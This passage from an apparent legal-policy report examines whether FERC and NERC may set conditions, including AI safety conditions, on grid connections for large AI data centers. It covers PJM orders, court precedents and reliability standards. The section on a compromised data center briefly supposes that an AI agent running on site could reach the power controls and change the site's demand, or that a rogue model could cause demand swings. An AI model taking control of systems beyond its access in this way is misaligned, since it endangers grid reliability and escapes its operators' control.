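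According to JD Supra's *DOE Directs FERC to Take Action on Large Load Interconnection* (2025), the Energy Department also argued that large connections directly affect wholesale rates, that states would keep their authority over retail sales and the siting of data centers, and that any other view would conflict with the Act's core purposes. The argument about wholesale rates is too broad if it relies only on new customers' electricity use, because every new factory adds to demand and *EPSA* requires a direct effect.

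### Costs that cross state lines

The argument is more persuasive about the cost of upgrades. In PJM, a power plant developer pays for the upgrades its request makes necessary. But a utility often adds a data center to the demand it already serves. It then usually plans the upgrades itself, and the costs go into the transmission rates for its whole zone. PJM checks only that the new equipment will not harm the wider system.

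Some upgrades become regional projects, and their costs spread further. For the largest reliability projects, PJM divides half the cost among its zones by their share of peak demand and the other half using a model of who uses the new line. If such a line costs $1 billion, a zone with 4% of peak demand pays $20 million toward the first half, even if it doesn't use the line according to the model.

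Buckeye, a power supplier, told FERC in comments on the proposal that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's zone, driven largely by data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion in transmission investment across PJM. Virginia's commission can protect Dominion's retail customers, but it has no authority over what a utility in Ohio pays for transmission. The Transmission Access Policy Study Group, which represents utilities that depend on others' lines, pointed out that a state's retail rules for data centers might not require that the money collected under them be used to reduce wholesale transmission rates.

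This resembles the problem in *Attleboro*, where each state could protect only its own customers. FERC already sets transmission rates, and this problem is a good reason for federal rules on who pays for transmission, but a much weaker reason for FERC to decide whether a particular data center may connect.

### The ban on ordering transmission to consumers

The 1992 law that let FERC order utilities to carry other companies' power also added section 212(h) to the Federal Power Act. This section bars FERC from issuing any order that requires, or is conditioned on, the transmission of electricity directly to an ultimate consumer. The ban also covers most deliveries to a middleman who would resell the power to the consumer, with exceptions for certain public bodies and sellers with their own wires. States keep whatever authority they have under their own laws.

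Suppose a state allows only the local utility to sell power to the campus, but the developer finds a cheaper supplier elsewhere. FERC would violate section 212(h) if it ordered the utility to carry that supplier's power to the campus. Opponents of Wright's proposal can argue that a federal right to connect would come close to such an order, since a connection is useless unless someone delivers power through it.

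The proposal's defenders can answer that rules for studying and making a connection do not force anyone to deliver power. FERC could also limit those rules to customers who already have access to transmission. PJM's tariff does this by defining which "Eligible Customers" may request transmission service. A retail customer qualifies only if the state requires the utility to offer it transmission separately or the utility volunteers to do so. Otherwise the utility requests the service on the customer's behalf.

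Section 212(h) stops FERC from forcing a delivery, but it does not expressly stop FERC from setting conditions on a delivery that a utility already makes. A federal safety rule that withheld transmission would therefore not violate this section, although it might exceed FERC's authority for other reasons. But where a state has kept its retail market closed, the section prevents FERC from offering developers direct access to outside suppliers as an incentive to meet federal conditions.

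### Data centers beside power plants

FERC first faced many of these issues in cases about co-located loads, which connect on the generator's side of its connection to the grid. Talen Energy owned most of the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and wanted to supply an Amazon data center next door. An existing agreement allowed 300 MW of load at the site, and PJM asked FERC to approve an amendment raising the limit to 480 MW. The utility companies Exelon and American Electric Power objected that the data center would benefit from the grid without paying its share.

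FERC rejected the amendment on November 1, 2024, by two votes to one. The majority found that PJM had not justified departing from its standard agreement. The decision did not prohibit co-location or settle whether FERC or the states regulate the connection of a retail customer. It left developers without clear rules, and in February 2025 FERC ordered PJM and its transmission owners to explain why their tariff was lawful without such rules.

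In FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), issued on December 18, the commissioners concluded that it was not. The tariff lacked clear terms for co-located customers and offered no suitable service to those willing to limit what they took from the grid. FERC directed PJM to create three new transmission services:

- **Interim service** supplies the customer when the grid has room, until the upgrades for full service are ready.
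- **Firm contract demand service** reserves transmission up to a fixed amount.
- **Non-firm contract demand service** also sets a fixed amount, but PJM can interrupt it.

Suppose the campus stood beside a 400 MW plant. Instead of reserving transmission for all 500 MW, it could arrange 100 MW of firm contract demand service and promise never to draw more than that from the grid. If the plant broke down, the campus would have to cut its use by 400 MW or run its own generators.

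These services affect how a data center uses electricity, but FERC placed the obligations on the Eligible Customer that arranges transmission for it. That customer may be a utility, a power marketer or, depending on state law, the data center itself, as JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains. This allowed FERC to regulate the data center's use of the grid while leaving open who regulates a retail customer's connection.

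On June 18, 2026, FERC largely kept this approach on rehearing. It set aside part of the December order and accepted only some of PJM's proposed changes, but approved certain rates and terms for the three services.

### Six orders instead of a national rule

Two weeks before the April 30 deadline to finish work on Wright's proposal, FERC announced that it would instead act by the end of June (Holland & Knight, *FERC To Act On Large-Load Interconnection Docket In June*, 2026). On June 18, the same day as the co-location decision, it sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction rather than proposing a national rule. The six are PJM, MISO in the central United States, SPP in the Great Plains, and the operators in California, New York and New England.

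Each operator and its transmission owners had to show cause why their tariff remained lawful, or explain how to fix it. FERC's concerns fell into five areas:

- how large customers apply for service and how engineers study them
- how to stop the cost of their upgrades from falling on other customers
- what terms apply to co-located loads and loads with their own generation
- what services to offer customers who can reduce their use
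- how to study generators together with the large loads they will serve nearby

PJM's order left out the terms for co-located loads because FERC was already dealing with them in the other case.

FERC suggested defining a large load as a new, single-site commercial or industrial customer that has a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connects above 69 kV, and is not part of a co-location arrangement. The hypothetical campus meets this definition. Wright's proposal would have covered a 30 MW customer, but FERC's definition would not. According to Bracewell (2026), each grid operator may propose a different definition if it can justify it.

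FERC already had a model in SPP's rules for "high impact large loads," which it had approved in January 2026. Those rules use the same 50 MW threshold for connections above 69 kV. SPP requires these loads to send it live data, have equipment that lets the transmission operator disconnect them remotely, and generally change their demand by no more than 20 MW a minute. At that rate, the campus would take 25 minutes to go from zero to full power.

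The commissioners said they decided against writing a rule mainly because they wanted to act faster. They had concluded that traditional rulemaking was too inefficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026). Chairman Laura Swett wrote that separate orders would let FERC achieve lasting reform "much more expeditiously," McGuireWoods reports. The orders also let each region fit the reforms to its own market.

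The choice also had a legal advantage, because FERC can accept changes that a grid operator proposes under section 205 without meeting the burden of proof it would bear under section 206. FERC "strongly" encouraged the operators to take that route. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, and he described the warning as "a statement of duty" rather than a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

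The orders did not change any tariff. FERC gave the operators 30 days to report whether their regions would have enough generation and 60 days to answer its concerns about the tariffs. The operators could request up to 90 more days to prepare their own proposals. PJM and its transmission owners requested more time, and in August FERC (2026) moved their deadline to November 16 and set a December 16 deadline for other parties' answers. It suspended the duty to respond for anyone who filed a suitable proposal by the new deadline.

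### What FERC claimed for itself

In the PJM order, FERC claimed exclusive authority over how transmission providers study service for large loads. This is narrower than Wright's claim of authority over the whole connection, and FERC argued for it more carefully. FERC reasoned that the study determines which upgrades the network needs, and that the cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates, which FERC sets. The study process therefore directly affects a rate under its jurisdiction.

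This reasoning follows the first part of the *EPSA* test more closely than does the argument that data centers raise wholesale prices by using more power. It also fits *New York v. FERC*, because FERC is regulating a transmission provider's decisions about its transmission system. The claim is still broad, because it covers a data center that appears only as growth in the demand a utility reports to PJM, even if the utility charges that data center a single bundled price.

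FERC can make that claim because it treats the utility as the transmission customer. The utility takes network service from PJM to supply all its retail customers, including the campus, so the study concerns the utility's own service. A state might object that this gives FERC influence over the bundled service it chose not to regulate in 1996. FERC would answer that it is setting the terms between PJM and the utility, not between the utility and the campus.

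FERC said the states would continue to regulate the specific terms of retail sales to large loads, decide which companies may make those sales, and control the siting and construction of data centers. It then said it did not need to address its jurisdiction over other aspects of adding large loads "comprehensively" at that time.

FERC's concerns nevertheless went beyond the study. It thought PJM's tariff might be unlawful because the tariff did not require hourly forecasts and live data about large loads, or equipment for disconnecting them remotely when reliability is at risk. It also noted the lack of rules on voltage ride-through and on how quickly demand may change. As with the co-location services, FERC proposed to place these duties on the transmission customer. For the hypothetical campus, that would usually mean the utility, which would then have to get the developer to cooperate.

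### The grid operators' answers

PJM, MISO and the operators in California and New York filed on November 16, SPP planned to file later that week, and New England's operator had filed the previous Friday, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. All six operators had submitted proposals by December 1, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares them.

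PJM's plan to study generators and large loads together in one year may not fully satisfy FERC, which had suggested that studying a large load should take no more than 60 to 90 days. PJM also does not expect to open the first application window under the new process until late November 2027. It asked FERC to let the new transmission services begin sooner, on March 16, 2027. Customers using these services would have to show they can cut demand within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a first failure and end it after a second.

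PJM also proposes a 50 MW cap, with some exemptions, on how much a retail customer can reduce its recorded grid use by running its own generation. A campus that used 500 MW and generated 200 MW on site could subtract only 50 MW, so PJM would treat it as needing 450 MW from the grid.

SPP limits how much the region will pay for each customer's upgrades. The limit is $500,000 for each megawatt requested or $25 million, whichever is lower. The hypothetical campus would reach the $25 million limit. If its upgrades cost $200 million, the region would fund $25 million and SPP would assign the other $175 million to the customer that requested the service, over up to 40 years.

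SPP would also offer a service for loads that can tolerate frequent interruptions, cutting their power completely whenever the local price rose above $25 per megawatt-hour. MISO proposes a public dashboard and standard contracts to recover upgrade costs. New England's grid operator would require customers who want firm service to bring new power supply. The operator and its transmission owners would charge an exit fee under the cost recovery agreement.

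New York's grid operator asked FERC for more clarity about jurisdiction in its comments on Wright's proposal. The operator cited FERC's rejection of a tariff from Tri-State, a power supplier in the West, as an example of the questions that large-load procedures had raised (NYISO, 2025). NYISO now proposes separate levels of firm and non-firm service, and another for customers that draw nothing from the grid. California's operator would keep local utilities in charge of connections and add an interim option for flexible customers.

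The proposals contain many conditions on large loads, and some are expensive to meet. The conditions Holland & Knight describe concern electricity supply, upgrade costs, and how a customer behaves on the grid, and none concerns what a data center computes. The proposals also show that FERC's approach will not produce uniform national terms, even on matters well within the agency's expertise.

### What remains undecided

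FERC has not said who has final authority over the physical connection. Suppose PJM's study finds that the grid can serve the campus once the utility replaces two transformers, and the utility replaces them. The utility still has to approve the campus's substation and sign a service agreement. FERC's claim of authority over the study does not clearly let it overrule a state commission that tells the utility to wait, or refuse a connection that the state and the utility want.

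The orders also apply only to the six grid operators and their transmission owners. RMI, an energy research group, notes that FERC encouraged utilities elsewhere to propose similar changes but did not order them to. Much of the Southeast and West therefore has no equivalent deadline. A data center in Georgia may use the same equipment as one in Pennsylvania and strain the grid as much without facing the new requirements.

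Courts may have to decide whether FERC's claim is lawful. In its July 2026 request for more time, PJM mentioned that parties had already asked FERC for rehearing or clarification, which is normally required before going to court. A court would probably be reluctant to review the show-cause orders yet because they contain only preliminary findings. It would be more likely to hear a challenge after FERC accepts or imposes a tariff.

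White & Case questions whether FERC has enough evidence to impose changes under section 206, since most of its record came from comments on a national proposal rather than from a case about each operator's tariff. FERC can avoid that problem by accepting the operators' own proposals under section 205, but this would not protect it from a jurisdictional objection. FERC lost the Detroit Edison case over a tariff that it had accepted rather than imposed.

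The answer matters for any later attempt to attach safety conditions to AI data centers. Wright wanted to speed up connections, and his letter describes faster AI development as one of the benefits. But if FERC adopted his theory and the courts upheld it, a later administration with different aims could ask FERC to set more of the terms on which data centers connect. Under the narrower claim FERC has made so far, its clearest authority is over determining how a new customer will affect the transmission system and what upgrades it will require.

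## Which conditions FERC may attach to electric service

Even if the courts accept Wright's theory and FERC gains authority over the whole connection between the campus and the utility's 230 kV system, sections 205 and 206 would limit the conditions FERC could attach. Under those sections, rates and terms of service must be just and reasonable and must not discriminate unduly between customers. An official who wanted to use the connection to make AI safer would have to justify each demand under those standards.

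### What the two standards measure

The Act does not define "just and reasonable." In its simplest use, the phrase means a price that covers the cost of service and gives the owner a fair return. For example, a utility might have $1 billion invested in transmission lines and spend $60 million a year running them. If FERC allows a 10% return, the utility can collect $160 million a year, ignoring taxes and depreciation. Spread over 8,000 MW of peak demand, that comes to $20,000 per megawatt, so the 500 MW campus would account for $10 million. The utility's customers could argue that 10% is too generous or that the utility didn't need some of the lines.

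FERC applies the same standard to terms other than price. In September 2026 it reviewed PJM's plan for a one-time purchase of new generating capacity, after an auction had fallen 6,831 MW short of what PJM needed. FERC accepted a cap on the average price and commitments of up to 15 years, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). PJM also wanted the companies that supply customers to post collateral of $1.5 million for each megawatt committed, or $750 million for a company responsible for 500 MW. FERC had doubts about this requirement because PJM had not justified the figure and had left those companies too little flexibility.

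The ban on undue discrimination allows a utility to treat customers differently if they differ in a way that matters to the service. A factory that lets the utility interrupt its power can pay less than a hospital that needs constant supply. The D.C. Circuit held in *Alabama Electric Cooperative v. FERC* (1982) that even a single rate may unlawfully discriminate against customers who cost less to serve.

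Electricity suppliers have already tried to treat data centers as a separate class of customer. In August 2024, FERC rejected Basin Electric Power Cooperative's proposal for special wholesale rates for cryptocurrency miners and other large loads, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter. FERC rejected the proposal without prejudice, so Basin could file another.

FERC applies these standards by comparing the service customers receive with what they must pay or do to get it. It does not normally consider whether a customer's business is good for the country. In the 1970s, civil rights groups tried to persuade FERC's predecessor to take on a wider role.

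### *NAACP v. FPC* and the meaning of "public interest"

In 1972 the NAACP and several other organizations asked the Federal Power Commission to require equal employment opportunity at the companies it regulated. Their proposed rule would have required affirmative action programs and let victims of discrimination by these companies complain to the Commission. The Commission refused because it considered its work to be economic regulation and saw no "necessary nexus" between that work and hiring. When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the Commission's lawyer described the issue as whether economic regulatory laws could serve as an "enforcement strategy."

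An appeals court had agreed that the Commission could not dictate personnel practices or punish companies for discriminating. But it thought the Commission could consider evidence that a company was a "demonstrated discriminator" when reviewing the company's rates or license.

In *NAACP v. FPC* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed that judgment but allowed the Commission to consider discrimination only where it affected rates. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that ending discrimination was clearly an important national goal and that Congress clearly could have told the Commission to pursue it. The Court had to decide whether Congress had done so.

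The NAACP argued more broadly that because the Act declares the business of transmitting and selling electricity to be "affected with a public interest," the Commission had a duty to advance the public interest, which included ending discrimination. The Court replied that the phrase was "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare." It had to be read in light of the statute's purposes, chiefly to encourage plentiful supplies of electricity at reasonable prices. Justice Stewart compared the NAACP's argument to a claim that the Commission could hear complaints of unfair labor practices just because Congress had made collective bargaining a national policy.

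The Court acknowledged that the Act had subsidiary purposes, including conservation and environmental protection. Three years earlier, in *Gulf States Utilities v. FPC*, it had required the Commission to consider antitrust issues when a utility sought permission to issue securities. Stewart thought the Federal Communications Commission could justify its employment rules for broadcasters because it had to ensure that programs reflected the tastes and viewpoints of minority groups, and a broadcaster's hiring could affect its programs. But nobody had argued that the Federal Power Commission needed similar rules to secure energy at reasonable prices.

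The NAACP partly succeeded with a narrower argument about costs. A utility may not charge its customers for illegal, duplicative or unnecessary expenses. Suppose a utility illegally denies a worker a promotion, pays someone else $80,000 to do the job, and later pays the first worker $80,000 under a court order. It has spent $160,000 on $80,000 worth of work, and the Commission should keep the extra $80,000 out of the utility's rates.

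However, the Court told the Commission to act only on costs that a court or another agency had quantified or could quantify. Justice Lewis Powell wrote in a concurrence that the Commission could only guess at some of the costs the appeals court had listed, such as the inefficiency of workers demoralized by discrimination.

A federal rule that made electricity depend on outside evaluation of AI models would resemble the NAACP's proposal in pursuing an important national goal through an agency that Congress created for a different purpose. It would also reach further in one respect, because the NAACP's rule would have applied to companies the Commission regulated, while an AI developer is only a customer of such a company.

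The exception for costs would help the official only a little. Suppose the utility spends $200 million on upgrades for the campus, and a security breach leads the developer to abandon the project with $150 million still unpaid. Other customers might have to cover that amount through their transmission rates, so FERC could reasonably require collateral. It might let a utility ask for less collateral from a developer that had passed a security audit, if there was evidence that such developers default less often. But a developer could skip the audit by posting the full amount, so this would not be a safety requirement.

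Chief Justice Warren Burger objected on practical grounds in his concurrence. Congress had made the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission responsible for employment discrimination, and he did not think it had meant to add another layer of regulation that could cause conflict between agencies. The same objection would arise if FERC judged AI models after Congress had given that job to another agency.

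### How far a "practice" extends

Section 206 also lets FERC correct a "practice" that affects a rate. A lawyer might stretch that word to cover the developer's conduct, since almost everything a company does can be called a practice.

FERC read "practice affecting rates" broadly after the California electricity crisis. In 2001 the state legislature replaced the board of the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, with one that the governor appointed. The state was also buying large amounts of power, and FERC thought the new board was not independent enough. It ordered CAISO to choose a new board through a process FERC laid out. FERC reasoned that the board's decisions affected rates, so the way CAISO selected its board was a practice affecting rates.

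The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *California Independent System Operator Corp. v. FERC* (2004). The court read "practice" in light of the surrounding statutory terms, such as "rate," "charge" and "classification," and limited it to methods that directly affect a rate or are closely related to one. It feared that a broader reading would let FERC pick a utility's chief executive or decide how it rented its offices. The Supreme Court later drew on this reasoning for the direct-effect requirement in *EPSA*.

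FERC had a better argument in *CAISO* than it would have for an AI safety condition. CAISO was a public utility under FERC's jurisdiction, and its board made decisions about the market in which California bought its power. If choosing that board was too remote from rates, so is deciding who may copy the model weights on a customer's servers. The court left FERC free to decide that CAISO no longer qualified as an independent operator under FERC's own rules. FERC would not have that option with the campus, which needs no such status from FERC.

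FERC has more latitude when it regulates what utilities agree to among themselves. The D.C. Circuit is considering whether FERC can make transmission owners sign certain agreements for projects a grid operator assigns them. Dreid (2026) reports that the court seemed skeptical in November that FERC had overstepped (*DC Circ. Doubts FERC Overstepped On PJM Project Rules*). A win for FERC might make it easier to impose uniform contracts on utilities, but these contracts concern transmission projects, not what customers do with their power.

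### New readings of an old statute

FERC lost the *CAISO* case while courts still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it early and has held it consistently.

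The decision leaves FERC some discretion. The Court recognized that Congress sometimes gives agencies flexibility by using words such as "reasonable," and "just and reasonable" looks like an example. A court would decide where that discretion ends and check that the agency had reasoned sensibly within it. It would probably let FERC choose whether a data center must ride through five voltage dips or six. But the court would decide for itself whether "just and reasonable" covers the testing of AI models, because that question is about where the discretion ends. It would have *NAACP v. FPC* as precedent, along with decades in which the agency claimed no such power.

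The major questions doctrine could further weaken the official's position. It requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The agency had found the authority in a little-used part of an old statute, Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programs, and the agency had no particular expertise in running the grid. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the majority was replacing the statute's text with its doctrine.

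*National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), decided earlier that year, is closer to the problem of AI safety. The Court blocked a federal workplace safety rule that ordered employers with at least 100 workers to require vaccination against Covid-19 or regular testing. It held that the agency could regulate workplace dangers, but could not regulate a danger people face everywhere just because they also face it at work. A dangerous AI model similarly threatens people wherever someone uses it, and it does not become a danger of the electricity system just because its developer buys electricity.

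The doctrine has no fixed threshold. A ride-through requirement would probably not trigger it, since FERC regularly works to keep the grid stable. A rule that let FERC decide which AI models companies may train probably would trigger it. FERC's lawyers could reply that the rule would affect only a few very large campuses, but the official proposing it would presumably want it to govern the whole industry. Even without the doctrine, the ordinary reading of the Act in *NAACP v. FPC* would be a serious obstacle to such a rule.

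FERC has been cautious in claiming authority. POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the agency promised to deal with large loads in a way that was "quick, efficient, and legally durable." In June it claimed authority over studies but not over the whole connection. According to White & Case, it left the docket for Wright's proposal open for possible action in regions without a grid operator, so it may still have to defend a broader claim.

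### PJM's plan to cut off new data centers first

PJM's request for authority to manage the shortage that data centers were creating presented FERC with a much easier case than conditions on AI safety would. Tom's Hardware reports that PJM's board expected about 70 GW of new large load by 2038, while about 15 GW of generation had retired since 2022. In July 2026 the board approved a package of proposals for FERC.

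The package defined a large load as a customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one connection, or at several within a mile of each other. Mondaq's *PJM Board Directs FERC Filing On Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) describes two proposals that used this definition:

- **A registry** of large loads would improve PJM's forecasts.
- **Interim Resource Adequacy Service** would be compulsory for new large loads that had not secured enough capacity of their own by June 1, 2027. They would have to reduce their demand before PJM used its other emergency measures.

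If the hypothetical campus opened in 2028 without its own supply, it would have been among the first customers to lose power in a shortage, while an identical campus already in operation would not. PJM proposed to pay the customers it cut off half of a rate it already used for emergencies. Local distributors would have administered the payments in coordination with the states.

On October 9, 2026, FERC accepted the definition and the registry in PJM's plan and rejected the rest. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the rejected parts included the proposed "bring your own new capacity" rules and the interim service. According to the Troutman Energy Report, FERC rejected some parts because they appeared to be outside its jurisdiction, and others because PJM had not shown that they were just and reasonable and free of undue discrimination.

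FERC's jurisdictional objection concerned retail service. According to Fox 32 Chicago, FERC thought PJM had gone too far in telling states and local utilities which customers to cut off and how to set rates. PJM could not fix this by submitting more evidence. In *EPSA*, customers chose to offer reductions in a wholesale market, and their states could bar them from participating. PJM's plan would have forced reductions on retail customers, which probably helps explain why FERC did not treat it like demand response.

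The discrimination objection was different because PJM might be able to answer it. If PJM could prove that new data centers without their own supply cause the shortages, it would have a reason to treat them differently from other customers. FERC had already accepted the 50 MW threshold for deciding which customers to count, but it was not satisfied that PJM had justified using it to decide who loses power first.

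Commissioner David Rosner, who wrote a separate concurrence, wanted state regulators to decide which customers lose power first. He would allow such cuts only when reliability required them and after PJM had exhausted voluntary reductions, according to Fox 32 Chicago. A concurrence in an earlier PJM case, FERC's *Docket No. ER26-1556-000*, urged PJM to work with the states because they have authority over procuring power and over where to build plants and lines.

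FERC's statements about jurisdiction do not bind a court. FERC also said only that parts of the plan appeared to intrude on state authority, which leaves it some room to accept a different version. But PJM had proposed the plan under section 205, so FERC could have accepted it without proving that the existing tariff was unlawful. The plan still failed, even though its goal was central to FERC's work. PJM would face the same jurisdictional problem if it voluntarily proposed an AI safety condition that governed retail service.

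### The market monitor's complaint

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, had already asked FERC to go further. In a complaint of November 25, 2025, it asked FERC to determine that PJM could deny transmission service to large loads it could not serve reliably. The monitor argued that PJM owes every customer reliable service and that adding data centers without enough generation would make service worse for everyone else.

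FERC denied the complaint on March 23, 2026. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026), FERC found that the monitor had not met its burden under section 206. The monitor had not shown either that PJM would violate any legal requirement without this authority or that PJM's governing documents were unjust and unreasonable. NERC's standards require PJM to calculate how much capacity it needs and to identify shortfalls, but not to fix them. FERC called the issues "very important" and said it was considering them in other cases.

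The order did not settle whether federal law would allow PJM to refuse large loads. The states disagreed about the complaint. New Jersey's utility board thought state oversight was not enough, because one state's large loads can raise costs and threaten reliability across the region. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, shared the monitor's concerns but opposed "rationing" connections. Consumer advocates from five states supported the monitor and argued that PJM's reviews were little more than a formality if PJM could never refuse a load. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club objected that the request was too vague and would intrude on state authority.

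An official who wanted FERC to impose AI safety conditions under section 206 would bear the same burden as the monitor but have a weaker case. The monitor could at least argue that adding a new customer when there is not enough power may harm existing customers.

### Ride-through, model weights and outside evaluation

The ride-through requirement in part (a) of the hypothetical rule fits both standards well because it protects other customers' service. FERC would still have to consider whether the voltage thresholds PJM proposed in November 2026 are reasonable. The Vanguard USA reports that PJM's provisions apply to large computational loads, so a developer might ask why they do not cover a chip factory with equally sensitive equipment. PJM could answer with evidence that data centers disconnect together and in much larger amounts.

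The weights audit and the outside evaluation are hard to justify if the only reason for them is that AI can be dangerous. Neither affects the electric service the campus receives or what that service costs, and under *NAACP v. FPC* the importance of a goal does not give FERC authority to pursue it.

FERC could probably collect some related information through the registry, which already records each site's location, capacity supply and schedule for increasing demand, according to T&D World. FERC could easily defend asking whether a campus trains models, because training makes thousands of chips work and pause together, which can cause rapid swings in demand. PJM would learn nothing useful about demand from asking whether anyone had tested the models for dangerous capabilities.

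### A compromised data center

The best argument for an AI safety condition starts from the grid's own needs. The campus's operators control most of its demand through the software that schedules computing jobs. An intruder who took over that software could stop every job at once, cutting demand by several hundred megawatts within seconds, and then restart them all. If the same software ran several such campuses, an attack could match the mass disconnection of July 22.

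This argument addresses the objections in *NAACP* and *CAISO* directly. The attack would threaten the supply of electricity, and PJM would have to pay for more reserves to guard against it. FERC could place the duty on the utility as the transmission customer, as it has done in its other orders on large loads. But the argument supports some safety measures much better than others:

| Measure | Does the risk of sudden swings justify it? |
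|---|---|
| Limits on how fast demand may change | Yes |
| Batteries or relays that enforce those limits even if the computers fail | Yes |
| A security audit of the systems that control demand | Probably |
| A security audit of who can copy the model weights | Only where the same access also controls demand |
| A test of whether a model running on site could take over the power controls | Possibly |
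| A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon | No |

Whether FERC may require an audit of model weights is a close question on some campuses. If one administrator's password opens both the weights and the job scheduler, an auditor who checks the scheduler's security will also learn something about the weights. The developer could separate the two systems, and FERC would then have no grid-related reason to keep examining the weights.

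An official could make a similar case for testing models, because a capable AI agent running on the campus might itself gain access to the controls and change the site's demand, either by accident or because someone told it to. That risk would justify testing whether the agent can reach those controls, but not a full evaluation before release or any testing of a model that the developer trained elsewhere and never ran on the campus.

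The official might also argue that a model good at cyberattacks threatens the grid wherever it runs, because a criminal could use it against a utility. The danger is real, but it does not depend on connecting this campus, since the model would be just as dangerous if its developer had trained it overseas. If FERC could impose conditions on this basis, it could also use electric service to regulate any company whose products might help someone attack the grid.

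FERC would also have to explain why it needed to examine models when electrical equipment could limit the swings. Batteries and relays that work independently of the campus's computers would protect the grid whether a hacker, a software bug or a rogue model caused the swing. Once a campus had installed them, the risk of sudden swings would give FERC little reason to ask what the campus's models could do.

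## Reliability standards that bind data centers directly

Under sections 205 and 206, FERC can reach the hypothetical campus only through PJM or the utility that serves it. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, lets FERC deal with the developer directly. It gives FERC jurisdiction over "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system" to approve and enforce reliability standards, and requires all of them to comply. If the campus is a user of that system, NERC can write standards that bind its developer and impose penalties for violations.

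*Title 16* of the U.S. Code defines the bulk-power system as the facilities and control systems needed to run an interconnected transmission network, plus the generator power needed to keep that network reliable. The definition excludes local distribution. It does not depend on whether a sale is wholesale or whether power crosses a state line, so the reliability standards apply inside ERCOT. They also apply to municipal utilities and other bodies exempt from FERC's rate powers. This section of the statute excludes only Alaska and Hawaii.

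### Whether a customer counts as a "user"

Congress did not define "user." The campus draws 500 MW from a 230 kV network, so it uses the system in the ordinary sense. The developer's lawyers could object that a household also uses power that has traveled over that network, and Congress surely did not expect families to comply with NERC's standards. They could add that the section uses a different phrase, "end users," for the people who pay NERC's fees. On their reading, a "user" is a company that moves or sells power over the network, not the customer who consumes it.

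The objection about households has a fairly good answer, because a household connects to local distribution, which the definition excludes, while the campus connects directly to the transmission network. The argument about "end users" is harder to dismiss, but an end user is still a user, and the statute covers "all" users. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide the meaning for itself. It might ask why NERC needed new registration categories for data centers two decades after Congress passed the law. FERC could answer that customers this large that behave this way are new.

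### From a draft standard to a penalty

Congress assigned the writing of reliability standards to an "Electric Reliability Organization" that FERC certifies, so FERC cannot write a standard itself. FERC certified NERC for this role in 2006. NERC is not a government agency, but its standards become legally binding once FERC approves them.

A new standard starts with a formal request that describes the problem. If NERC's Standards Committee authorizes the work, a team drafts the text, NERC collects comments, and industry members vote. When NERC put the data center drafts to a ballot, it reminded voters that a company and its affiliates get only one voting membership in each industry segment (NERC, 2026). A draft that passes goes to NERC's board and then to FERC.

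FERC may approve a proposed standard if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how the standard would affect competition. If FERC disapproves the standard, it must send it back to NERC for more work. FERC can also order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter. An official who wanted a new duty for data centers could therefore start the process through FERC, but NERC would still write it.

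NERC keeps a registry of the companies that must comply. According to FERC, regional bodies, including one for Texas, do most of the checking through audits, spot checks and investigations of disturbances, under NERC's oversight. If NERC finds a violation, it can impose a penalty after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The penalty takes effect no earlier than the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC. The company has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, but asking does not suspend the penalty. FERC can also enforce a standard on its own, even against a company that is only "about to" violate it.

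Section 316A of the Act caps penalties under section 215 at $1 million per violation for each day it continues, and inflation adjustments had raised that cap to about $1.58 million by 2025. For comparison, the campus would spend $600,000 a day on energy if power cost $50 per megawatt-hour. Actual penalties can be much smaller, because they must bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and take into account any effort to fix it promptly. *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, from the law firm Steptoe, nonetheless warns data center developers of "substantial" enforcement risk.

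The hypothetical rule would withhold power until the developer complied, whereas Section 215 mostly relies on penalties for violations. Under the statute, NERC's penalties may include "limitations on activities, functions, or operations," so NERC might restrict how a campus runs after a serious violation. Such a restriction would still be quite different from requiring a license to receive electricity.

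### The disturbances behind the new rules

The evidence for regulating data centers begins with the loss of about 1,500 MW of load in July 2024, which NERC described in a January 2025 incident review, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line and caused a lasting fault. The line's breakers opened to isolate the fault, then automatically closed again to test whether it had cleared. It had not, so each attempt caused another voltage dip, with six faults in 82 seconds.

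Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the utility's protective equipment worked as intended. The data centers' own equipment caused the loss of demand. A typical data center has batteries that power its servers during a brief dip, after which the servers return to grid power. The controls on many of these systems count the dips. After three within a minute, they treat the grid as unreliable, move the site to backup power and keep it there until someone switches it back by hand.

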